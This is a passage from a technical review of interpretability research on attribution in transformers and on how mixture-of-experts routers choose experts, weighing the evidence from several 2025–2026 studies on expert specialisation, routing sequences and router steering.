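These tests let attention change freely after each removal, so they do test prediction, but only of the ranking. None of the experiments measured whether removing "France", which has a credit of 5.06, would lower the logit by that amount, as the credit seems to imply. Hong and colleagues also state that DePass doesn't explain why a head attended to one token and not another. They expect that extending their additive method to queries and keys would take a lot of computation, because the number of terms would grow with the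 square of the number of parts.

### Frozen attention in circuit tracing

Circuit tracing looks for the internal parts that produced an answer and the connections between them. The direct test is activation patching, which replaces one part's activation with its value from another prompt and reruns the rest of the model. This is slow for thousands of parts, so researchers often estimate the effects of patching from gradients.

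*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) improves the estimates by changing the backward pass. It holds attention weights and normalisation factors constant and replaces each nonlinear function with the multiplier it applied to the recorded input. Where the model multiplies two signals, $x_1$ and $x_2$, the method halves the gradient, because gradient times input would otherwise assign the full product $x_1x_2$ to each signal and count it twice.

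They tested this on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about Alice and Bob. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, an older language model, the correlation with the measured effects of patching was 0.006 for ordinary gradient estimates and 0.956 for estimates from the modified backward pass. Attention could change in the patched runs, so an attribution that ignores such changes can still predict interventions very well. The gains were smaller for attention outputs, and the comparison doesn't show how much freezing attention helped, because the researchers froze several things at once.

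*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rules in a system that finds important neurons, groups them and has language models describe each group. It leaves the forward pass unchanged and stops all gradients through queries and keys. At any layer, the products of the hidden-state values and their modified gradients then add up exactly to the logit. The tracing method comes from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects.

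Llama 3.1 8B gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5% when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Switching off a group of neurons that the system had labelled "Dallas Texas" cut this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off a group associated with capital cities made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. The frozen backward pass had therefore found neurons that affected the answer. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) also blocks gradients through attention weights, and it uses integrated gradients to check whether its linear approximations have biased the choice of neurons.

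### When the choice is the explanation

Freezing attention can remove the part of the computation that a reader most wants to understand. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered with "B". The graph with frozen attention showed a direct connection from the "B" in the list of options to the "B" in the answer. That connection is correct, but it doesn't explain why the model chose B over A or C. Kamath and colleagues say this missing information makes such graphs useless for many prompts.

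Their remedy is to split the attention score by feature. Before the softmax, the score is a product of the query token's and key token's hidden states. If each hidden state is a sum of features, which are directions that represent recognisable concepts, the score is a sum over pairs of features. In the multiple-choice question, "correct answer" features on the text of option B contributed to the score of the heads that carried "B" to the answer.

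A prompt about whether the colour of a banana is yellow comes close to the two-expert example. Haiku output "Yes", but output "No" when "red" replaced "yellow". Both answers drew on features of the word "banana", and differences between those features didn't explain why the answers differed. The colour determined which attention heads carried the information. Yellow and banana together raised the scores of one set of heads, and red and banana raised the scores of another.

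Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one only where those heads computed their queries. The answer changed from "Yes" to "No". This is strong evidence that the choice of route determined the answer, because the intervention didn't change the information the heads could carry.

Splitting the score still doesn't fully explain the attention weight. The softmax normalizes scores across all tokens, so a token can gain weight because another token's score fell. Finding such effects requires manual inspection. In another experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to alter 3–10% of the heads to change an answer, possibly because other heads began attending when the altered ones stopped. When they froze attention in the remaining heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. Predictions made with attention held fixed can therefore overstate the effect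 of removing a head.

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) take a related approach. They split the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable parts and find that an attention score is high when features of the query and the key align in those parts.

### Tracing credit through the scores

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) combines credit for selection and credit for content in one calculation. Its method, UNPACK, starts with how much each head and MLP added to the target's logit. It divides a head's credit among the tokens the head attended to. It then divides each token's share among the earlier components that wrote to the hidden states involved, with equal thirds going to those that shaped the key, shaped the query and supplied the value. It treats MLPs similarly,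 using each neuron's input as the score. It repeats this process until all the credit reaches the input tokens.

Dividing credit in proportion to signed contributions can produce very large shares when the contributions nearly cancel. If two components contribute 5 and −4 to a score, the sum is 1, and their shares are 500% and −400%. UNPACK prevents this by never dividing by less than 80% of the sum of the contributions' absolute values, here 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. The shares become 69% and −56%, which add up to about 14% of the credit, so UNPACK gives up the exact sum that makes fixed-route methods attractive. In a trial on ten prompts, removing the limit made the results unusable, but any limit of 20% or more gave the same rankings of the names.

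The researchers tested several versions of UNPACK on GPT-2 small, using 100 sentences like the one about Alice and Bob. The correct name received the most credit in 51–97% of sentences when credit followed keys, queries and values, and in only 1–21% when it followed keys alone. They didn't test a version that followed values alone, which would be the closest equivalent of frozen attention, so the experiment doesn't show how much better the attribution becomes when selection gets credit.

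A high score for "Alice" could also reflect simple copying, so Chen and colleagues traced the logit of the wrong answer, "Bob", minus that of "Alice". Earlier research had found that the second "Bob" triggers a mechanism that suppresses the name. In the best version of UNPACK, the first "Bob" received 22.2% of the positive credit and the second received 7.3%. In control sentences with no repeated name, the name in the second position received 23.9% of the credit for its own logit. Copying alone wouldn't give the same word such different credit depending on its role in the mechanism. The gap also appeared in five models from the Pythia family, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

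All of these results come from one well-understood task. The equal split among keys, queries and values is also a convention, since the forward pass doesn't record how to divide the credit. A similar rule for the two-expert model, giving half the credit to the routing score and half to the content, would assign $x_1$ and $x_2$ 3 each. Neither credit would match the effect of changing the corresponding feature. Chen and colleagues say that UNPACK shows what the model computed, not what it would compute if someone changed the input.

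### Routing in real expert layers

Most mixture-of-experts models blend several experts, so the router affects the output through the blending weights as well as the selection. If $r_e$ is the router's score for expert $e$ and $K$ is the number of experts it keeps, a common design computes

$$w_e = \frac{e^{r_e}}{\sum_{e' \text{ selected}} e^{r_{e'}}}, \qquad y = \sum_{e \text{ selected}} w_e E_e$$

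where $E_e$ is the output of expert $e$. The derivative of $y$ with respect to a selected expert's score is $w_e(E_e - y)$. Some gradient therefore reaches the router and shows what a slightly different blend would do. For an expert that the router didn't select, the derivative is zero, however close it came. If $K = 1$, the weight is always 1 and the router gets no gradient at all, as in the two-expert example.

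The selection still jumps when $K$ is larger. Suppose a layer keeps two experts. Expert C always ranks first, scoring 1 above A and B, which are nearly tied for second. Whichever of the two is selected gets a weight of $1/(1+e)$, or about 0.27. If A would output 6 and B −2, a tiny change in the scores can move the layer's output by 0.27 × 8, or about 2.2. Blending the selected experts' outputs makes the jump smaller than 8 but doesn't remove it. Near-ties are common enough in practice that rounding alone can change the selection, as Ma and colleagues found.

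If the router is linear, an analyst can divide credit for its choice exactly among the parts of the hidden state $h$. The lead of A over B is $r_A - r_B = h^\top(u_A - u_B)$, where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the router's stored vectors, and each part of $h$ contributes one term to this sum. In the two-expert example, the routing score is $x_1$ itself, so $x_1$ gets all the credit for the choice. It is 0.1 above the threshold, so it can fall by that much before the credit of 6 for $x_2$ stops applying. An analyst who reports this split next to the fixed-route split doesn't have to decide how much of a single total belongs to the choice.

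### Why a forecasting model picks its experts

In *RPATH*, Abraha and Lucet (2026) use a post hoc method to trace the choice of expert back to the input. They study Time-MoE-50M, which forecasts time series such as temperatures and has 12 layers that each select two of eight experts. They blank out stretches of the input, measure how much an expert's weight changes, and use the results to score each time step. They then alter the high-scoring stretches to see whether the selected experts change.

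Gentle alterations, such as smoothing, changed the selection in 1 of 300 cases, while aggressive ones, such as blanking or reversing a trend, changed it in 299. Gentle changes to the input should therefore rarely invalidate a fixed-route attribution for this model by changing the selection. By contrast, Moirai-MoE, which picks the experts whose stored centres are closest to the input's representation, changed some of its selections on every input even under gentle alterations, though only about 20% per input.

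The evidence that RPATH finds the right time steps is weaker. Altering the highest-scoring stretch changed the selection in 50% of 420 cases, against 24% for the lowest-scoring stretch, so the scores are informative. But simpler methods did nearly as well. The selection changed in 50.5% of cases with RPATH, 48.1% with all time steps treated as equally important, and 47.4% with one step blanked at a time. With gentle alterations, RPATH did no better than random scores, and both changed the selection in 4.3% of cases.

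Abraha and Lucet also set the 20 highest-scoring time steps to zero, which made the forecast worse in 91 of 140 samples. Zeroing those steps changes both the experts' inputs and which experts run, so the larger errors don't show how much the choice of experts contributed.

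## What the choice of an expert reveals

Methods such as RPATH trace a router's choice back to the input. To use the result as an explanation, a reader also needs to know what the chosen expert does, and researchers disagree about how well anyone can describe that. Some describe experts for Java code or for closing brackets in formulas, while others have found an expert that handles both C++ directives and kitchen spices.

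### The layer and its balancing penalty

For a token with hidden state $h$, a mixture-of-experts layer with $N$ experts usually computes

$$r_e = h^\top u_e, \qquad p_e = \frac{e^{r_e}}{\sum_{e'=1}^{N} e^{r_{e'}}}, \qquad y = \sum_{e \in S} w_e E_e(h)$$

where $u_e$ is the router's stored vector for expert $e$, $E_e(h)$ is that expert's output, and $S$ is the set of the $K$ experts that the router selects. Models differ in the weights $w_e$. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, describe a layer that uses $p_e$ unchanged. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which several groups have studied, rescales the selected weights so that they add up to 1. If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the layer keeps two, the weights are 0.64 and 0.24 under the first rule and 0.73 and 0.27 under the second. Only the first pair shows that the rejected experts had some support. Some models also have shared experts,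 which process every token and so never appear as a choice.

Without a correction, training tends to settle on a few experts and leave the others almost untrained. Developers therefore often add a load-balancing loss, a penalty for uneven use. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, analyse a simplified form:

$$L_{\text{balance}} = \sum_{e=1}^{N} \Big(\bar p_e - \frac{1}{N}\Big)^2$$

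Here $\bar p_e$ is the average of $p_e$ over the tokens in a batch. Other versions allow some unevenness. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) penalises an expert only if its average falls below 0.05% or rises above 0.40%, in a layer where an equal share would be 0.39%. With this penalty, up to 6% of experts went unused, compared with 30–32% under earlier settings.

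Balancing limits what the choice of expert can reveal. Suppose every hidden state is the sum of a part $\mu$ that all tokens share and a part that differs from token to token. The shared part adds $\mu^\top u_e$ to the score of expert $e$ for every token. If that amount were much larger for one expert, the router would favour that expert for every token and incur the balancing penalty. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove, for small scores, that when a router is close to the minimum of the balancing loss, $\mu$ adds about the same amount to every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The choice of expert would then reflect only how a token differs from the others.

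Real training only partly minimises this loss. In the deep layers of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model trained with a balancing loss, the router suppressed the shared direction, but the router of Trinity-Mini, whose developers balanced its experts without such a loss, did not. Trinity-Mini was also trained with a different optimiser, and its hidden states didn't become more alike with depth, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

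### What a trace contains for one token

Ternovtsii and Bilak published part of a routing trace for the sentence "The film was released in December 1995 and received positive reviews." Their model has four layers of 256 experts. The table shows the top two experts in the first layer for four of the words.

| Token | First expert and weight | Its typical tokens | Second expert and weight | Its typical tokens |
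|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 136 (0.95) | film, Qu, movie | 0 (0.05) | a punctuation mark, Were |
| December | 240 (0.74) | August, September, July | 196 (0.26) | La, Er, par |
| 1995 | 75 (0.56) | Tri, cost, red | 181 (0.44) | national, international, Pol |
| positive | 41 (0.81) | is, Bell, Mah | 240 (0.19) | August, September, July |

The trace contains only the expert numbers and their weights. The lists of typical tokens come from a separate analysis of the text that each expert processes, so the readable part of the explanation is post hoc. The lists fit the choices for "film" and "December", but the tokens for expert 41 have nothing obvious in common. The second expert for "positive" is the one labelled "months", so either the label is incomplete or the choice has no simple reason.

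### Does the router sort text by topic?

Because the router only multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, similar hidden states must get similar scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick express this as a bound for any two tokens $i$ and $j$:

$$\lVert P h_i - P h_j \rVert \;\le\; \lVert P\Pi \rVert \, \lVert \Pi (h_i - h_j) \rVert + \text{remainder}$$

$P$ is the router's matrix, and $\Pi$ keeps only the directions in which the hidden states vary most. The remainder is small if those directions account for most of the variation. The paper describes similarity between hidden states as both necessary and sufficient to explain similar expert use, but the bound supports only sufficiency. In the paper's measurements on five models, token pairs with similar hidden states had similar scores, while pairs with different hidden states could have similar or different scores. Two tokens can therefore share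 an expert even when their hidden states differ.

Some researchers conclude that understanding expert choice is at least as hard as understanding hidden states. This doesn't strictly follow, because a coarse summary of something complicated can still be simple. For example, a thermostat's on/off state depends on the weather, but you can understand it without knowing meteorology. Whether expert choices are a simple summary of hidden states is an empirical question.

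At a coarse level, the choice of experts follows the type of text. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared 100 web texts with 100 mathematical ones, more similar texts used more similar experts, and pairs from different collections were less similar. The choice also depends on context. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" went to much the same experts in everyday text and in code, but in later layers it went to increasingly different ones.

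The pattern is less clear within a subject. One study ran 60 models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics questions through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, it listed the most-used experts that together handled 80% of the routing. It then measured the overlap between two solutions as the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on either. Solutions to the same question by different writers overlapped by about 60%, no more than solutions to different questions by the same writer. Two solutions to the same question by the same writer overlapped much more. The choice of experts therefore depended on the writer about as much as on the question.

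The 60% figure means little by itself. If a model used its experts almost evenly, each list would contain about 80% of them, and two random lists of that length would overlap by about 67%. The important evidence is the comparison between conditions, which shows that a reader can't infer from shared experts that two texts address the same problem.

The choice can also depend on what the model is about to write. In its later layers, gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts to read a hard exam question as to read a passage about the history of Wimbledon. The experts differed once the model began to answer the exam question. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that the last layers were preparing the opening of the model's reasoning, which is the same for every prompt. They found no comparable effect in a model that doesn't produce such reasoning. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a trace of the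 prompt may contain almost no information about the prompt's content.

Routing traces can carry a great deal of information even if a person can't interpret any one expert choice. An algorithm may be able to recover text from thousands of these choices, and security researchers treat them as a leak that could let an eavesdropper learn about a user's query.

### A committee that serves every subject

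In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that routing is mostly independent of subject. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, into nine areas such as mathematics, law and biology. In three models, they averaged the routing weights for each area and listed the top experts. The lists for different areas overlapped by about 87% on average. In each layer, one to five experts ranked consistently high across the areas. They call this group a "standing committee", and it received up to 70.5% of the total routing weight.

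This is compatible with load balancing. A balancing loss evens out the use of experts over all tokens, whereas Wang, Xu and colleagues by default recorded the routing only at the last token of each prompt. At that point in a multiple-choice exam, the model is about to answer, whatever the subject. The committee may therefore specialise in producing answers, much as the late layers of gpt-oss-20b seem to prepare its opening words.

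One of their experiments fits this reading. They suppressed the committee in DeepSeek-V2-Lite one layer at a time and reran the exam. The share of correct answers fell from 39% to 12%, 9% or 3%, depending on the layer, and the share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to 36–38%. But they acknowledge that they didn't suppress an equal number of other experts for comparison, so the damage isn't evidence about committees in particular.

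They also repeated the analysis on web text in ten languages and again found small groups with a large share of the weight, from 12% to 66%. But the members were often different, so a group used for every subject in one exam isn't necessarily used for every kind of text. In layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for example, the exam committee was experts 4, 14, 47 and 61, while the web committee was experts 4, 6, 22 and 25.

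### Mixed reasons for choosing an expert

Both analyses start from categories that people chose, such as law or mathematics, whereas Lasy and colleagues start from the model's own features. They find these with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For every expert, they pick the 20 features that best predict its selection, have a language model describe each feature, and sort the descriptions into about 50 topic clusters.

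They argue that if each expert had a single domain, its 20 features would all fall into one cluster. Random features would spread over about 16.6 clusters. The average was 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B, a smaller open model. One expert responded to both medical conditions and electronic components.

The prediction that a single-domain expert would cover only one cluster is strict, because a broad field like medicine could fill several of the 50. An expert only in medicine might therefore cover 3 or 4. The procedure also assigns each feature to at most one expert, which could split up a topic that several experts share. Even so, 11 clusters is hard to reconcile with one topic per expert.

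Lasy and colleagues offer two reasons for the mixture. Unrelated topics rarely occur together, so one expert can handle both with little interference. Load balancing may also contribute if batches are small. A batch of a few documents covers few topics, but the loss still pushes the router to spread its tokens over all the experts, which breaks up each topic. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also point to small batches to explain an earlier finding that experts lose their specialisation when developers balance each small batch separately. In their account, the shared direction changes from batch to batch, so the router can't learn which directions are informative.

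A list may still describe a mixed expert. RouterInterp writes one from the 45 features most relevant to each expert. To test the description, a language model reads it along with 100 passages containing highlighted tokens, and judges which passages match. The router had sent the highlighted tokens to that expert in only 15 of the passages. The score is F1, which combines the share of the model's positive judgements that are correct with the share of those 15 passages it finds. A perfect score is 1.

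| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Judging every passage a match | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The descriptions help predict when the router will choose an expert, but not nearly well enough to replace the router. In one version of the test on gpt-oss-20b, 47% of the positive judgements were correct, about three times the rate expected from guessing, and they covered 64% of the true cases.

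### Narrower roles in what experts produce

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, ask what an expert contributes after the router has selected it. They train sparse autoencoders on the output of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. Since the layer's output is a weighted sum, the strength $f_i$ of an active feature $i$ splits exactly among the experts:

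$$f_i = \sum_{e \in S} w_e \, (a_i^\top E_e(h)) + b_i$$

where $a_i$ is the autoencoder's stored vector for the feature and $b_i$ is a constant. In layer 30, the highest routing weight averaged 0.23, but the largest contributor to a feature supplied 51% of the positive contributions on average. More than half the features in each layer had exactly one dominant expert, meaning one with at least a 20% share of the feature's contributions averaged over a large body of text.

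The features that an expert dominates often share a theme. In layer 30, expert 50 mainly produces features for Java and Android, expert 57 for front-end web code, and expert 93 for geography and weather. Geometry and arithmetic also have separate experts. These roles are narrower than "code" or "mathematics", so an analysis by broad subject could easily miss them.

The labels still simplify heavily. Each autoencoder has about a million features, so an expert in layer 30 dominates roughly 9,000 of them on average. The label "Java" describes a frequent theme in a sample of up to 2,000 of those features. The split is exact for the autoencoder's features, but the features reproduce the layer's output only approximately.

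The results of Zhuo and colleagues and Lasy and colleagues may both be right. Lasy and colleagues study why an expert is selected, and those reasons can vary even if the expert's main contributions have a theme. They also studied models with 32 and 64 experts per layer, and in a layer with 128, each expert has fewer topics to cover. Applying both methods to the same layer would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models, but nobody has done this yet.

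### Are the neurons inside experts easier to read?

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, make the strongest case for readable experts. They compared six mixture-of-experts models with six dense models, which have one large sub-network per layer. They trained simple classifiers to detect each of 58 concepts, such as "verb" or "denominator in a formula", from the activations of a few neurons. If a single neuron is enough to detect a concept, it is probably close to monosemantic. Classifiers using one neuron often scored nearly perfectly in the experts but much worse in the dense models, and the gap was larger for models that use a smaller fraction of their experts.

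But the procedure gives mixture-of-experts models many more chances. Herbst and colleagues tried every layer in dense models and every expert in every layer in mixture-of-experts models, then reported the best result for each concept. The dense Qwen3-4B has 36 candidates, while Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144. An expert's classifier also uses only the tokens that the router sent to that expert. In the larger Qwen model, that is about 310 of the original 5,000 tokens on average, and a quarter of those, about 78, form the test set.

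The best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. If all 6,144 classifiers were truly right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the best would score about 95% by luck. The best of 36 classifiers with 1,250 test tokens each would score about 82%. Real errors aren't independent, so this calculation only illustrates how much luck could raise the best score. Herbst and colleagues describe a training set and a test set but no third set for choosing the best classifier, so they appear to have chosen it on the same tokens they used for the reported score.

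The router's filtering can also raise scores on its own. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are denominators, a classifier that always answers "denominator" gets an F1 of 0.95 without using any neuron.

The comparison matched models by the number of parameters active per token, and also included OLMoE-1B-7B against the dense OLMo-7B, which has about as many parameters in total. OLMoE still did better, so total size probably doesn't explain the result. But OLMoE had 1,024 candidates and OLMo-7B had 32, and the comparison doesn't correct for that difference. The trend across models has the same weakness, since Mixtral, which uses the largest fraction of its experts and had the lowest scores among the mixture-of-experts models, has only 256 candidates. Choosing the best expert on one set of tokens and scoring it on another would remove the effect of lucky selection, and dividing dense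 layers into groups of neurons would give the models equal numbers of candidates.

The result is still good evidence that these models contain clean detectors somewhere. But the expert named in a trace is rarely the best detector for a concept, so the result is weak evidence that this expert is easy to interpret.

### From neurons to labels

Herbst and colleagues also labelled every expert in 14 layers. A language model wrote each label from 20 passages in which the expert had changed the hidden state most. The labels suggest that the experts perform narrow tasks. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in typeset formulas, another completes the rules of role-playing games, and a Qwen expert handles Iranian provinces and districts. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8.

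That test used ten passages in which the expert was most active and ten from other experts, so judging every passage a match would score 0.67. Lasy and colleagues tried the same labelling method on their harder test, where it scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. For 19% of the OLMoE experts, the description was so narrow that it scored zero. The labels seem to describe experts at their most active, but a trace also lists every time the router chose an expert that then did something less distinctive.

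One expert was completing "i.e." in 11 of its 20 passages, so the language model labelled it as predicting the second half of abbreviations. The label failed because the expert was completing words such as "jungle" and "Answers" in the other passages.

Herbst and colleagues also wrote new sentences to fit the labels of 30 OLMoE experts. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the labelled expert should be active at the second "the" and promote "room". The router consistently chose the labelled expert for its own sentences, and that expert was usually among the eight largest contributors to the target word. The ranking adds little, because OLMoE runs only eight experts per token. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, but an average OLMoE expert is left out 87.5% of the time. The useful evidence is the router's consistency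 on sentences written to fit the labels, which shows that these labels do predict some choices.

### Experts built to be readable

Some researchers design models to make the experts or their neurons easier to interpret. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) presents MoE-X, which uses ReLU neurons so that most are off at any time. Its router estimates how many neurons each expert would switch on and chooses the experts with the fewest. The choice of an expert therefore shows that the router expects it to be among those with the fewest active neurons, but doesn't indicate a topic.

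The models are small and were trained on records of chess games, where the true state of the board is known. Coverage measures how well the best single neuron detects each property of the board, and reconstruction measures how well the board can be recovered from the neurons together. Switch is an ordinary mixture-of-experts design. Monet, by Park and co-workers, uses a very large number of small experts in the hope that each will represent one concept.

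| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Monet, two versions | 0.312 and 0.283 | 0.528 and 0.482 |
| Switch | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Switch with ReLU neurons | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X (ReLU neurons and new router) | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Most of the gain over Switch came from the ReLU neurons, and the new router added little. Yang and colleagues matched only the parameters active for each token, so MoE-X has four times as many neurons to search as the dense model. This gives coverage the same bias as the comparison by Herbst and colleagues.

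MoE-X loses little accuracy. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. On one collection of web text, the small MoE-X scored 19.42 against 18.36 for Switch, but the medium version scored 14.78 against 15.43. Results on other texts were also mixed.

Monet scored below even the dense model. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because Monet builds its experts' scores from shared components, so the experts can't vary independently. The designers of a rival model ran this test, and only on chess. Lasy and colleagues cite a finding by Park and colleagues that routing becomes more interpretable with many more experts.

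Ternovtsii and Bilak leave the experts alone and change the router. Each expert has a "semantic anchor" $a_e$, a learned vector, and its score is

$$r_e = \tau \, \frac{h^\top a_e}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert a_e \rVert}$$

where $\tau$ is a learned scale. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so the score depends only on their directions. In matched models, perplexity was 12.57 with anchors and 12.45 with an ordinary router under one training schedule, and 12.52 against 12.57 under another. Scoring the experts took about three times as much computation, though this is a small part of the total.

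The anchors made the experts no easier to understand. Three language models rated the typical tokens of 2,041 experts for coherence on a ten-point scale, and the anchors raised the average by only 0.12 to 0.18, which wasn't statistically significant. About half the experts in either design specialised in punctuation, word endings or grammatical words. Ternovtsii and Bilak see the benefit as being able to trace each choice to a similarity score. An ordinary linear router offers nearly the same benefit, since an analyst can also split its scores exactly. In both designs, the stored vector is a list of 512 learned numbers, and an analyst still has to find out what it represents.

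A single expert choice is also less informative than a combination of choices. A layer that selects eight of 128 experts for each token has more than a trillion possible sets to choose from. Ye and colleagues look for clearer meanings in the sequence of experts across layers.

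## Sequences of experts and experiments that change the routing

Ye and colleagues argue that the sequence of experts a token passes through can have a clear meaning even if the individual experts do not. They call the experts polysemantic and the sequences monosemantic. For their main example, they traced 500 colons through Qwen3-30B-A3B and recorded the top-scoring expert in each of its 48 layers. The sequences were visibly different when the colon marked a type in Python code, introduced a list or separated hours from minutes.

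### What the router can read

Because the router's score for expert $e$ is $h^\top u_e$, it responds only to the part of the hidden state $h$ that lies along the stored vectors $u_e$. To isolate this part, Ye and colleagues stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix $R$ and factor it by singular value decomposition, $R = U\Sigma V^\top$. They keep the columns of $V$ with non-zero singular values, which span every direction that any $u_e$ uses. Projecting $h$ onto these columns splits it in two:

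$$h^{\text{read}} = VV^\top h, \qquad h^{\text{blind}} = h - VV^\top h, \qquad R\,h^{\text{blind}} = 0$$

The last equation holds because $h^{\text{blind}}$ is perpendicular to every $u_e$. Suppose there are two experts with $u_A = (1, 0, 0)$ and $u_B = (0, 1, 0)$, and the hidden state is (2, 1, 5). The scores are 2 and 1, the readable part is (2, 1, 0) and the unreadable part is (0, 0, 5). Changing the 5 to −50 does not change the router's choice, but the chosen expert still receives the −50 as input.

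The readable part has at most 128 of 2,048 dimensions in Qwen3-30B-A3B and at most 32 of 2,880 in gpt-oss-20b. Any component of it that raises every expert's score equally has no effect on which experts are chosen. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) removes this component before analysing the router.

### Does the routing signal change at every layer?

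Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the top expert from each part of the hidden state. The table gives the probes' approximate accuracies across six models.

| Part of the hidden state | Expert at this layer | Expert at the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Readable by this layer's router | 99% | 35% |
| Unreadable | 67% | 65–75% |

The 99% result confirms that the split works, since the readable part completely determines the scores. The 67% result shows that a probe can predict a choice from information that cannot affect it at this layer. The unreadable part is predictive only because its contents are correlated with the readable part.

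The readable part contains a substantial amount of information about the next expert. Probes that used it were right 35% of the time in models with 32 to 128 experts per layer, while probes that saw a random 2% of the hidden state's entries were right at most 6% of the time. Ye and colleagues say that the readable part contains almost no such information, but the unreadable part also has far more dimensions for a probe to use.

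They conclude that the control signal rotates from layer to layer, as experts turn content into the next layer's signal. As further evidence, they report that the unreadable parts of adjacent layers' hidden states had a cosine similarity of 0.75–0.90, while the readable parts were much less alike. Some of this difference follows from the sizes of the two parts. If the hidden state did not change at all between two layers, and each router read 128 random directions out of 2,048, the readable parts would have a similarity of about 0.06 and the unreadable parts about 0.94. The measurements therefore don't establish that experts rewrite the signal, because the next router may read other directions that were already in the hidden state.

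A firmer result is that, in the middle layers, the unreadable part encodes most of the information about the text's language and the token's identity and position. This would explain why tokens from different languages can follow the same sequence of experts.

### How many tokens belong to a coherent group?

To test the claim about sequences, Ye and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text through gpt-oss-20b. They grouped tokens that had the same top expert in each of nine middle layers. One group contained the English word "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contained Adidas, McDonald and the Chinese name for Lenovo.

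With 32 experts per layer, there are 32⁹, or about 35 trillion, possible sequences. If routing were random and even, on average only one or two pairs among the 10 million tokens would share a sequence. Finding many groups is therefore strong evidence of structure, but it doesn't show that most tokens belong to one. Ye and colleagues describe their examples as representative of thousands of coherent groups but don't report what fraction of tokens these groups cover. If there were 5,000 groups of 20 tokens, they would cover 1% of the text.

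*Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2026) reports counts for a different model, which has 24 layers of 16 experts. Its 7.18 million test tokens took 6.26 million different sequences, so at least 74% of the tokens had a sequence that no other token shared. This figure doesn't carry over to gpt-oss-20b, because sequences of nine layers would overlap more often than sequences of 24, but it shows how easily a trace can become almost unique to one token. A reader can't interpret such a trace by looking up other tokens that took the same route.

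Gu and colleagues also found that some common sequences mainly process names, punctuation or verbs of speech. They built a variant in which neighbouring layers share a router, which cut the number of observed sequences to 5.11 million. They then paused the training of such a model early, found its 500 most frequent sequences and allowed only those for the rest of training. Its average score on eight tasks was 48.86%, compared with 48.71% without the restriction. The model evidently didn't need millions of distinct sequences to perform at that level.

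Ye and colleagues measured coherence on clusters they constructed rather than on the recorded sequences. At each layer, they sorted the readable parts into 32 clusters by similarity, did the same for the unreadable parts, and grouped tokens with the same cluster numbers across nine layers. They then sampled 100 groups of each kind, and an automated check rated at least 95% of each kind as interpretable. Groups based on the readable part were more varied, with an average of 4.3 distinct tokens in a sample of ten, compared with 1.1 for the unreadable part. Groups based on the unreadable part mostly repeated one token, which makes them easy to interpret but uninformative.

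This supports the idea that the readable part encodes something more abstract than the word itself. The researchers didn't apply the same check to the tokens of a single expert, so the result doesn't compare sequences with single experts. Coherence also doesn't show that the particular experts in a sequence affect what the model writes next, since tokens could share a sequence simply because their hidden states are similar.

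### Forcing a token onto a sequence

Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, tested the influence of routing directly in Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each target, such as clock times or religion, they ran a few typical tokens through the model and noted which expert most often ranked first in each layer. They then added a constant to the router's score for that expert while the model was generating text. This added the expert to the selected set, and the router still chose the other seven.

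Moving a colon in Python code onto the clock-time sequence raised digits from 9% to 79% of the characters the model wrote next. With a random sequence, the figure was 2%. The choice of experts therefore changed the text, although many outputs were long strings of digits and not valid times. Part of the effect came from the text itself, since each digit makes another more likely. Forcing only the first four tokens raised the share to 60%.

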